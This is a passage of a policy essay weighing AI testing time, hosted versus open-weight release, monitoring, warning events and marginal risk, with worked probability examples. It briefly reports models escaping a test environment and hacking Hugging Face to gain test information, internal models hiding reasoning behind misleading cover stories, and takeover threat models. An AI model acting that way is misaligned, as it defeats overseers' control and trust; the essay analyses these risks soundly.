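A smaller trial might be better still. Suppose the developer offers the hosted model to a tenth of its users in period one, and that this cuts both the benefit and the expected permanent loss to a tenth. If the trial is certain to reveal the danger, the expected value is 1 − 1.2 + 9 = 8.8. If the trial has only a 10% chance of revealing it, as Gans assumes for use on this scale, the developer would still know too little to release the model in period two, and the trial would be worth −0.2. Fisher and Hanemann make the same point about land, where much depends on how much development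 it takes to get the information.

None of this justifies releasing a model to find out whether it helps people to start a pandemic.

### How long to wait

A developer should keep waiting as long as another month of testing is worth more than a month of use. Suppose a model would bring a benefit of 1 a month until newer models replace it in three years. It has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and publishing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 150. If the model is dangerous, each month of testing has a 50% chance of revealing the danger.

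The table shows what each further month of testing is worth if the testers have found nothing so far. The last column is the chance of danger, multiplied by the 50% chance of finding it and by the loss of 150.

| **Month of testing** | **Chance of danger at the start of the month** | **Expected loss avoided** |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 7.50 |
| 2 | 5.3% | 3.95 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 2.03 |
| 4 | 1.4% | 1.03 |
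| 5 | 0.7% | 0.52 |

Each month of waiting gives up a benefit of about 1, so the developer should test for four months and then publish if nobody has found a problem, at which point the remaining chance of danger is 0.7%. If the testers had only a 5% chance of finding the danger each month, the first month would avoid an expected loss of 0.75, so it would be better to publish at once. Good testers can therefore justify a longer wait than poor ones, up to the point where they have learned most of what they can.

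Waiting longer can also give researchers better tools. Gan compares a pause for safety research now with an equally long pause later in the development of AI. Stronger models may make the later research more productive, and less of it will be out of date by the time it is needed. But a later pause leaves people unprotected in the meantime. In Gan's main scenario, the early pause is better even if research becomes three times as productive over the period.

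A developer can release a model gradually. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a technology that a company can scale up but never scale down. People learn about the technology both from its use and as time passes. The company may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company may scale up at each point in time, and revising the cap as evidence arrives. The company may still scale up more slowly than the cap allows, which lets it stop at a lower level if bad news arrives. Keeping that option also benefits everyone else.

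While a developer hosts a model, it can follow such a speed limit by admitting more users in stages, but it cannot do so once the weights are public.

Waiting can be valuable even if nobody learns anything new about the model, because it gives other people time to prepare. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention vaccines and AI safety research. Commey examines giving selected defenders access to a model before the public gets it. Early access gives them a head start only if they finish their protective work before the weights come out and before sophisticated attackers obtain an equivalent model elsewhere.

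In Commey's baseline, such attackers need a little over a year on average. If the defenders need three months on average, his assumptions imply a 14% chance that they finish in time when the developer waits two weeks and a 74% chance when it waits six months. Z.ai waited slightly less than two weeks with GLM-5.3.

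## If the harm would be permanent under any deployment, does open release still matter?

Once the waiting and testing are over, a developer must still choose between hosting a model and publishing its weights. Someone who fears a permanent catastrophe might doubt that this choice matters, and could argue as follows:

1. The feared harm is catastrophic and permanent.
2. A hosted model could cause it too.
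3. Withdrawing the model after the harm would repair nothing.
4. Therefore, it makes no difference whether the developer hosts the model or publishes its weights.

All three premises may be true of a pandemic, but the conclusion does not follow. They cover how bad the harm would be and whether it could happen, but not how likely it is. Suppose a pandemic would kill a million people whichever kind of model contributed to it. If the chance of that pandemic is 1% with a hosted model and 10% with an open-weight one, the expected death toll is 10,000 with hosting and 100,000 with open release.

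The argument therefore also needs the premise that the harm is equally likely under both forms of deployment. Premise 3 does not establish this, because it covers only withdrawal after the harm. A developer can also withdraw a model before the harm occurs, which shortens the exposure time and so lowers the chance of the harm.

### When the form of deployment makes no difference

The missing premise is sometimes true, for instance if all the risk comes at the moment of release. Much the same holds if a catastrophe develops more slowly but without warning, unless the developer retires the model for another reason, such as having a better one.

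The form of deployment may also not matter because the risk is too high either way. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and no sane passenger would agree to it. Häggström thinks AI companies take a similar gamble with everyone's lives when they release ever stronger models.

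People disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% chance of human extinction in order to develop advanced AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, prefer something close to the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic bomb test, when some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

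In the earlier example with a hazard of 1% a year, the risk was 0.5% for a hosted model withdrawn after six months and 9.5% for an open one. If the catastrophe were human extinction, a developer with a risk limit of 2% could host the model but not release it openly. Under Compton's limit it could do neither, so the difference between the two risks would not affect its decision unless it ignored that limit.

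Häggström warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's to each release separately. If every release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same concern about open-weight models, since the risk from each may look acceptable while the total risk becomes substantial.

### Danger before any release

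The choice between hosting and publishing a model comes too late to prevent harm that occurs while the developer is still testing it. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026), they were trying to steal information that would help them do well on a test. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026), so no policy on open weights would have prevented the break-in.

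The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, argued soon afterwards that open-weight models are the mildest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading lab. He also fears leaks more than releases, because one person with access could copy a closed model, whereas developers publish open models only after testing them and after similar models have been available for some time.

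The weights of a hosted model might leak, which weakens the case for hosting, but publication is certain to put them in other people's hands. If the hosted model in the example has a 10% chance of leaking on its first day, its risk rises from 0.5% to 1.4%, still far below the open model's 9.5%.

A developer can also use a model extensively without releasing it to the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for programming, agentic tasks and generating data, and had no plans to release it.

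*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that their employers could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones.

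Restricting a model to internal use keeps most people from misusing it, but doesn't stop it from acting against its developer's intentions during training or testing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The sceptical argument is right about this second kind of danger.

The same applies if a government builds the dangerous model for itself. In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his main fear was an authoritarian government using AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This fear does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. Amodei thought the most dangerous model might be one China trained in secret for its army and security services.

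After an accident, though, it matters again who holds the weights. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype after the break-in and restricted researchers' access to it. If the weights had been public, anyone with suitable hardware could still have run it.

### Monitoring and repeated attempts

The operator of a hosted model can stop some people who try to misuse it. People can use an open-weight model without going through its developer, so for these models Tse and colleagues shift the effort against misuse to the original training and to defences in the wider world.

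Monitoring is most useful when an attacker needs several attempts. Suppose he needs the model's help each time he tries to make a weapon, and each try succeeds with probability *s*. After each failure, there is a probability *d* that the operator notices and blocks him for good. If he would otherwise keep trying indefinitely, his chance of ever succeeding is

*s*/(*s* + *d* − *sd*).

The table shows his chance if he gives up after 50 tries.

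| **Chance of success per try** | **Hosted, operator notices 30% of failures** | **Hosted, operator notices 2% of failures** | **Open-weight** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 44% | 64% |
| 90% | 97% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If an attack is difficult enough to take many attempts, an operator that misses most of the failed attempts can still prevent most successful attacks. It can do little about an attacker who needs only one good answer, so the sceptical argument is nearly right in that case. The table overstates the benefit of hosting if blocked attackers can return under another name.

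Monitoring can also help against later attackers, because an operator that learns of a hazard can patch or withdraw the model. OpenAI could do neither for downloaded copies of the larger gpt-oss model, which Casper and colleagues report had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

### The race between warning and catastrophe

A *warning event* is a near miss, a smaller harm or a test result that reveals the danger before the permanent harm occurs. A developer that learns of the danger this way can withdraw a hosted model, provided the permanent harm has not already occurred.

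Suppose warnings arrive at a constant rate of *w* a year and the catastrophe has a constant hazard rate of *h* a year, independently of the warnings. In any very short interval of length *dt*, the chance of a warning is about *w dt* and the chance of the catastrophe is about *h dt*. When one of them finally happens, the chance that it is the warning is therefore

*w*/(*w* + *h*).

Withdrawal may take a further *L* years, because people have to investigate the warning and agree on what to do. The chance of no catastrophe during that time is exp(−*hL*), so the developer withdraws the model in time with a probability of

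*w*/(*w* + *h*) × exp(−*hL*).

The table gives some examples, with a delay of three months in the last column.

| **Warnings per year** | **Hazard per year** | **Warning comes first** | **Withdrawal comes in time** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 49% |
| 2 | 5 | 29% | 8% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0% | 0% |

These figures assume that people keep using the model until a warning or the catastrophe occurs. In practice, a developer may replace a model after a year or two in which neither has happened.

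Only warnings that people act on should count towards *w*. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to AI agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the company's network, but decided that stopping the test was unnecessary. If a developer acts on only one warning in four, two warnings a year count as 0.5, and the chance that a useful warning comes first falls from 95% to 83%.

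The response can also be quick, as when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order.

No one can end access to open weights after a warning, but the warning can still lead people to build defences. The next table compares the chance of catastrophe over ten years, assuming two warnings a year, a hazard of 0.1 a year and a response that takes effect three months after the first warning.

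| **Response to the first warning** | **Chance of catastrophe in ten years** |
|---|---|
| The developer withdraws a hosted model | 7% |
| Defences remove 90% of an open model's hazard | 15% |
| Defences remove half of an open model's hazard | 42% |
| Nobody can reduce an open model's hazard | 63% |

If defences removed the whole hazard within three months, open release would be no more dangerous than hosting in this example. The advantage of hosting therefore depends on the warnings, how good the defences are, how long they take, and whether attackers can switch to a rival model after the withdrawal.

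In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander (2026) uses a similar idea to decide which dangers people should campaign against in advance. He thinks the public dislikes preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, and often too strongly, once they begin. His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face break-in. Campaigning for early action uses up a lot of political goodwill, so he would do it only where waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late. He is neutral on open weights, and accepts that his position means tolerating some billion-dollar hacks and some deaths.

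### Biological misuse

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that open release would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation once models can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The comparison is with a world where nobody publishes such models and the hosted ones have good safeguards.

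Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. Greenblatt says COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thinks open release would raise the annual chance of a pandemic like it by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would account for 30,000 deaths a year, so the rest of his estimate must come from a larger increase or from worse pandemics. He calls the figure quite uncertain, mainly because it depends on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

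The deaths would be permanent in both of the worlds Greenblatt compares. The sceptical argument depends on the number of deaths being the same in both, but he estimates a difference of 100,000 a year.

Greenblatt still thinks that releasing such models probably does more good than harm, because he thinks it helps reduce a greater danger: that much stronger AI systems will later take control from humanity. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies retrain models and study how they work inside, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people.

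Twenty percent of the world's eight billion people is 1.6 billion deaths. By these numbers, a year of open release would make up for its 100,000 deaths if it reduced the later toll by one part in 16,000. But Greenblatt also says that open weights may help outsiders make AI more capable, which could increase the danger. If the net effect were to raise the later toll by one part in 16,000, open release would cause another 100,000 deaths instead. His conclusion depends far more on whether open release makes a takeover less likely than on the number of deaths from bioterrorism.

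One commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted the benefit to research, writing that safety researchers had barely used the weights of the large models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide most of the benefit by publishing small models, which become useful to bioterrorists later than large ones do. Greenblatt says the benefits of open weights would be much lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

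Greenblatt does not campaign for these releases, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also advises people who worry mostly about AI takeover not to campaign against them. He would rather they press companies to keep their safety promises, remove virology from the training data of open models and support better screening of DNA orders. He thinks screening could eliminate most of the risk at this level of capability.

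Greenblatt thinks open release probably becomes harmful once models can make AI algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast, or can keep themselves running and spread without human help. He is less sure about models that greatly speed up research into new biological weapons, but expects releasing those models openly would be harmful too. He wrote this in June 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so these conditions are now more useful than his verdict on the models of that time.

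In August 2025, Greenblatt applied his reasoning to OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model* (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). He guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 extra deaths in expectation, and would have guessed more if OpenAI had been the only developer publishing such models. He tentatively supported the release, and mentioned that his own organisation, Redwood Research, would probably find the model useful.

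A commenter with laboratory experience replied that existing tests are a poor measure of the real biological risk because they do not test manual skills, such as using a pipette without contaminating a sample. If this is right, amateurs will often fail and come back for more help, which gives the operator of a hosted model more chances to notice them. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody else sees these repeated requests.

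Alexander expects a warning before a biological catastrophe. Most bioterrorists are ineffective, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. At the first stage, an anthrax mailing might kill two people instead of one, and he expects the government to panic and ban everything in response.

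The objection Alexander takes most seriously is that bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving fast, so nobody may attempt an attack between those two stages. If there is one attempt a year on average and the stages are a year apart, the chance of at least one attempt between them is 63%. With one attempt every five years on average and stages six months apart, it is 10%. Alexander thinks that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking will alarm the public anyway.

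A ban on open-weight releases after the first small attack could stop developers from publishing stronger models, but it could not recall those already in circulation. Alexander's plan therefore works only if the model that prompts the ban is much weaker than one that could help start a pandemic.

Greenblatt fears that heavy media coverage of an early attack could inspire others, as he thinks has happened with mass shootings in the United States. After such an attack, the operator of a hosted model could tighten its filters or withdraw the model before anyone imitated the attack.

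Defences against pathogens are also slow, and Amodei expects them to take several years even in the best case. Suppose the defences in the earlier table still remove 90% of the hazard but take three years instead of three months. The open model's risk over ten years then rises from 15% to 34%. The hosted model's risk stays at 7%, because its developer can end access without waiting for a vaccine.

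### Cyberattacks

Small cyberattacks are so common that a catastrophic one would probably come after many warnings. Alexander therefore opposes spending political effort on a ban in advance. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with open-weight models, and governments to intervene long before the internet collapses. Much of that damage would be repairable.

But people may not recognize another ordinary attack as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, and investigators who do not know which model an attacker used cannot tell which developer to warn. The operator of a hosted model can at least search its own records.

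Some targets also take a long time to repair or patch. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of hackers making digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, which could overload the power grid and burn out transformers that take years to replace. Operators of power and water systems often leave known software flaws unfixed for years because they cannot interrupt the service or the company that wrote the software no longer exists.

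The sceptical argument is therefore weak for attacks on browsers and other frequently updated software, where the developer of a hosted model can restrict access while others repair the flaw. With open weights, the repair may still come in time. For a power station that won't be updated for five years, a warning about an open-weight model helps much less, but withdrawing a hosted model still stops attackers from using it to plan another attack.

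Hosting also lets a developer look for warnings while few people can cause harm. OpenAI initially gave only trusted testers access to the strongest cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In the terms of the race, this restriction should lower *h* more than it lowers *w*, because testers look for dangers and are much less likely than the public to include criminals.

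### Loss of control

Loss of control means people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. Alexander believes this danger justifies early action. A hostile AI would try not to alarm anyone until it was ready to strike, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor, and a superintelligent one would be clever enough to wait. Researchers may also need years to prepare.

If Alexander is right, *w* could be close to zero for the most dangerous systems. Mills's sources describe signs that warnings are already becoming less reliable. Companies have relied on reading the reasoning models write down before they act, but researchers told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story". This makes the power to withdraw a model less useful, because the developer may not know there is a reason to withdraw it.

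Even without warnings, open release can create more chances for something to go wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a single person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable AI agent without safeguards, and that "there may be no wrestling back control" afterwards. If a million people have a copy of such a model, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing this, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. The operator of a hosted model can refuse to run an agent instructed to survive and spread, though it may fail to recognise one.

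Alexander nevertheless thinks that open weights add little to the danger of a takeover. In August 2026 he estimated that the best open-weight models were about six months behind the best closed ones. If companies learn to make their closed models safe, those models can use the six months to warn people and help them prepare. Otherwise, the closed models are already dangerous, and open weights are not the main problem.

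*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the EA Forum, reaches a similar view for a different reason. It argues that rogue AI systems would gain little power by copying themselves across the internet, so people should worry more about AI inside influential institutions. It adds that if open models caught up with closed ones, developers should give defenders time to use a new model, perhaps through an API, before publishing its weights.

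*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) makes the opposing case that nobody has a plan for a loss of control in open models, because the protections companies use for hosted models fail once the weights are public. Even perfect control of one company's AI does not stop somebody else from running a powerful open model without precautions. The essay also calls open models an important public good and does not support regulating them now.

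The essay quotes a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo was not confident, but expected that by the time an open model became dangerous, governments and companies would have an "army of superintelligences". These systems could discover a terrorist group using the open model, and limit the damage if the group succeeded anyway.

The essay objects that this would require close surveillance of people around the world who use open models, and few AI leaders are willing to defend such surveillance. No country could impose it alone. The superintelligent defenders may also come too late, because they do not yet exist and AI models that can help with biological weapons are already appearing.

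This disagreement is mostly about what people would do with a six-month lead. The lead is a real advantage, but to use it, the company that first saw signs of the danger would have to recognise them and tell others. Other developers would then have to agree that the evidence was serious and stop publishing similar models, either by choice or because a government made them.

### Open misuse as a source of warnings

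Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think the misuse of open models could provide an early warning. If developers regularly publish slightly stronger models, criminals will try each one, and their first successes will probably be small. Governments can then react before the models become much more dangerous. A closed model may seem safe only because its developer has filtered the requests and nobody has given it a seriously harmful instruction. Closed models could therefore become much more capable before the public noticed.

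Özcan and colleagues report that misuse can spread almost immediately after an open release, which gives some support to the idea that such warnings come early. Open release would then raise the rate of warnings as well as the hazard. Suppose a closed model produces 0.5 public warnings a year and has a hazard of 0.1, while an open one produces four warnings a year and has a hazard of 0.3. The chance that a warning comes before the harm is 83% for the closed model and 93% for the open one.

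People can go on using the open model after the warning, however, so 93% is not the chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The main benefit comes from keeping later, stronger models out of circulation. This is a reasonable argument for publishing models that can do only limited damage, but it fails once the published model can itself cause the permanent harm.

The warnings would also have victims, and Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year gives a sense of how many people might die. A society weakened by a pandemic could also be less able to deal with an AI takeover. If the published model could automate AI research, a government that finally wanted to slow AI development might no longer be able to, because people everywhere would already have what they needed to continue.

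Safety tests can reveal a danger before anyone is harmed. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and antirez wants an international safety organisation, because he thinks no company should judge the safety of its own models alone. But Häggström doubts that tests are enough. Testers cannot try every situation that a model will meet, and a clever model may hide what it can do. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, for example, people kept discovering new abilities for months.

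Companies could also publish more of what they learn from misuse and accidents involving their closed models. This would give the public many of the warnings that open release provides, without giving criminals the weights. Some of this information now reaches the public only through leaks. Mills learned of the fears inside Anthropic and OpenAI from people familiar with the companies' private debates.

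## Does withholding one model help when others offer the same capability?

Withdrawing a dangerous model, or refusing to publish it, does little to lower the risk if the people who would misuse it have a *substitute*. A substitute is another model or tool that gives the same person an equivalent capability.

### Marginal risk

The *marginal risk* of a release is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk. An analyst first names a threat and the people likely to carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then asks what risk open models add, how easily people could defend themselves against it, and how much of the answer rests on assumptions.

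In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use them too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop, and good defences were hard to find. Nobody could recall either kind of model, so a release can be irreversible and still add little risk.

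Many early warnings about open models included no comparison with other sources of the same capability. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. In a summary for the research institute Stanford HAI, they called one MIT study a cautionary tale because it had not compared open models with closed ones or with a web search.

Findings about marginal risk go out of date. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of its 2024 report, stated that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with biological or chemical weapons than public sources did, and called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear. Two years later, GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for a popular browser. If a developer later revises its estimate of marginal risk, it can't undo a release based on the old estimate.

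### One model's release and a capability's spread

When a developer publishes the first open-weight model that can do some dangerous task, no one can withdraw that capability. If a second developer then publishes an equally capable model, that release is also irreversible, but the public already had the capability. Conversely, a developer may withdraw a hosted model completely while the capability stays available in a rival's published weights.

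Anyone could download GLM-5.2 for most of the 19 days when Fable 5 was switched off in June 2026, so the shutdown withheld only the capabilities that GLM-5.2 lacked. Those were still substantial, because GLM-5.2 was well behind the strongest American models, even though CAISI thought it was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release.

Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* on 26 June that open models had made it pointless to argue about restricting Anthropic's strongest models. On CAISI's evidence, this was slightly premature. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 two months later, and it did almost as well as Mythos Preview on one exploit benchmark.

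Marginal risk is also misleading when several developers rely on it at once. Suppose two companies are each about to publish a model that would create a hazard of 1% a year, and that the second model adds nothing once the first is out. Each company can truthfully say that its own release makes no difference, given the other's, yet the two releases together add the full 1%. Neither company can reduce the hazard by holding back alone, so only an agreement or a rule that binds both would help.

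### How far behind are open-weight models?

If open models trail closed ones by some months, withholding a new closed model may delay the spread of its capabilities by about that long. Several groups have measured the gap.

The most detailed measurement for hacking is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. The testers gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a weak cipher. The tasks ranged in difficulty from those suited to someone with a technical background but little security experience to the eight hardest, which suited experts with at least ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier.

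AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges, and the ranges lack the defenders and alarms of a well-protected network. The testers also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so they may have slightly underestimated what those models can do.

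AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. But AISI warned that the result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

Researchers at Epoch AI combine many benchmarks into an index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) used a version of the index for hacking skills and found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that open models' general ability had lagged that of the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

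The newest figures, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), are based on a different general index. He counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The model had not got worse, but the gap on this measure grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

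| **Measured by** | **Ability** | **Open-weight model** | **Gap** |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated attacks on networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General index | Best open models, on average | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 3 months |
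| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Amazon Ergo (American) | 6 months |

The rows use different tests, so they cannot show a trend. The measured gap can depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compared results from 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public data, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One possible reason is that developers train on material that resembles the public tests.

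### Why the gap is not the time an attacker needs

All these figures compare the dates on which models reached the same score. A developer needs to know how long a particular attacker would have to wait for something good enough for a particular job, and that wait can be much shorter or longer than the gap between those dates.

Withholding the best model delays attackers less if the job doesn't require it. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, so for a while anyone can study the fix and work out the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 do this for six Firefox releases. It produced working exploits that needed one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on the hacking index, but an attacker had no reason to wait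 for a better model to do this.

Some attackers can also get a closed model's capabilities by stealing the weights, getting around the hosted version's safeguards, or buying access through an intermediary.

Some attackers must still wait for a capability after a rival publishes its model's weights, because they lack the hardware to run the model. Moonshot AI, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year or less. An attacker with only a home computer may therefore lag well behind one who can rent a data centre. An attack also takes work that benchmarks hardly measure, such as choosing a target and staying undetected.

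Finally, the gap starts on the day a closed model became public. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company never releases its model, the gap has no public start date.

### Who has to wait?

Commey's model replaces the single gap with a separate waiting time for each group. Commey compares hosting, early access for selected defenders, immediate open release with safeguards that skilled users can remove, and immediate open release with minimal restrictions.

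If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated attackers, such as spy agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute. They find one at a rate of λ_S a year, so their average wait is 1/λ_S years. Defenders, including the many volunteers who maintain free software, find one at a rate of λ_D a year. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its total rate is the sum of the rates for each route. For example, rates of 0.2 a year for theft and 0.3 a year for rival releases add up to 0.5 a year, which gives an average wait of two years.

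Commey treats opportunistic attackers separately, as people who would misuse a model that anyone can download but would not go to much trouble to find a substitute.

To find out whom withholding delays most, suppose a group gets access after *T* years and keeps it. If people discount the future at a yearly rate ρ, the access is worth exp(−ρ*T*)/ρ, compared with 1/ρ for immediate access. Averaging exp(−ρ*T*) over all possible waiting times gives

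λ/(λ + ρ),

which is the share of the full value that the group keeps despite the restriction. The share rises with λ, so withholding the model costs defenders a larger share than attackers exactly when attackers find substitutes faster.

In Commey's baseline, attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for access (λ_S = 0.95) and defenders wait 1.43 years (λ_D = 0.70). At a discount rate of ρ = 0.35, attackers keep 73% of the value of immediate access and defenders keep 67%, so defenders lose a larger share of the value under the restriction.

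The ranking can easily reverse. If defenders found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at only 0.2, attackers would have an 82% chance of still lacking one after a year, compared with 22% for defenders. Publishing the weights would then mostly help the attackers.

Withholding a model may still be right even when it hurts defenders more, because it can keep the capability from opportunists. Commey suggests that opportunists have hardly any access to substitutes, so an open release would give them almost the whole capability. That is plausible only until a rival publishes an equivalent model. Opportunists who could never steal the first company's weights can then download the rival's, and withholding the first model no longer stops them.

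### When open release beats hosting

Commey derives a threshold for λ_S above which publishing the weights is better than hosting the model. In the simple version of his model, sophisticated attackers do harm *H* each year once they have the capability. After an open release, the discounted total is *H*/ρ. If the developer hosts the model, attackers have to wait, and the total falls to *H*/ρ × λ_S/(λ_S + ρ). Hosting therefore prevents discounted harm of *H*/(λ_S + ρ), the difference between the two totals.

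Let *B* be the net value of everything else that changes with open release. It includes the benefits to users and the stronger defences, minus the opportunists' misuse and a one-time cost for losses that arise because nobody can recall the weights. Open release is better if *B* is greater than *H*/(λ_S + ρ), which means

λ_S > *H*/*B* − ρ.

Suppose *H* and *B* are both 1 and ρ is 0.35. The threshold is then 0.65 a year, so the developer should publish if sophisticated attackers would otherwise find a substitute within about 18 months on average. If the one-time cost were higher by 0.5, *B* would fall to 0.5 and the threshold would rise to 1.65. The developer should then publish only if attackers would otherwise find a substitute within about seven months on average.

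If the cost rose by another 0.5, *B* would be zero and there would be no threshold. Hosting would be better however quickly sophisticated attackers found substitutes, because it would still prevent some harm, while publishing would have no net benefit. The sceptic's claim that "they will get it elsewhere anyway" is therefore not enough to justify an open release, because it covers only the sophisticated attackers and doesn't show that *B* is positive.

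### A head start for defenders

Giving defenders early access works only if they finish their protective work before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights τ years later.

Suppose defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ. The chance that defenders finish in a short interval *dt* around time *t* is μ exp(−μ*t*) *dt*, and the chance that attackers still have no substitute then is exp(−λ*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from 0 to τ gives

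μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute, if the developer never publishes. The second is the chance that either event happens within the period.

In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ = 4), and the developer waits a year. The chance of success is about 11.0%, and an unlimited wait would raise it only to 11.1%. But if defenders also needed three months on average, the chance would be 50% with the same one-year wait.

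The formula treats the defenders' work as a single project, but some defenders would finish long before others, some of their fixes would not work, and one of them might leak the model.

### What the model recommends

With Commey's baseline numbers, giving defenders a head start of 1.72 years has the best welfare score, −1.067 (closer to zero is better). Immediate release with safeguards scores −1.112, hosting −1.459 and minimally restricted release −1.955. Commey advises against treating the 1.72 years as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

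He then varied 13 of the inputs together and recalculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations.

| **Policy** | **Share of combinations in which it is best** |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Hosted access | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% |

Commey chose the inputs and their ranges to illustrate how the mechanisms compete and did not estimate them from data, so the 43.6% figure is not the probability that open weights with safeguards are best. Hosting's share rose to 32.3% when he widened the ranges, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%, and fell to 7.7% when he narrowed them.

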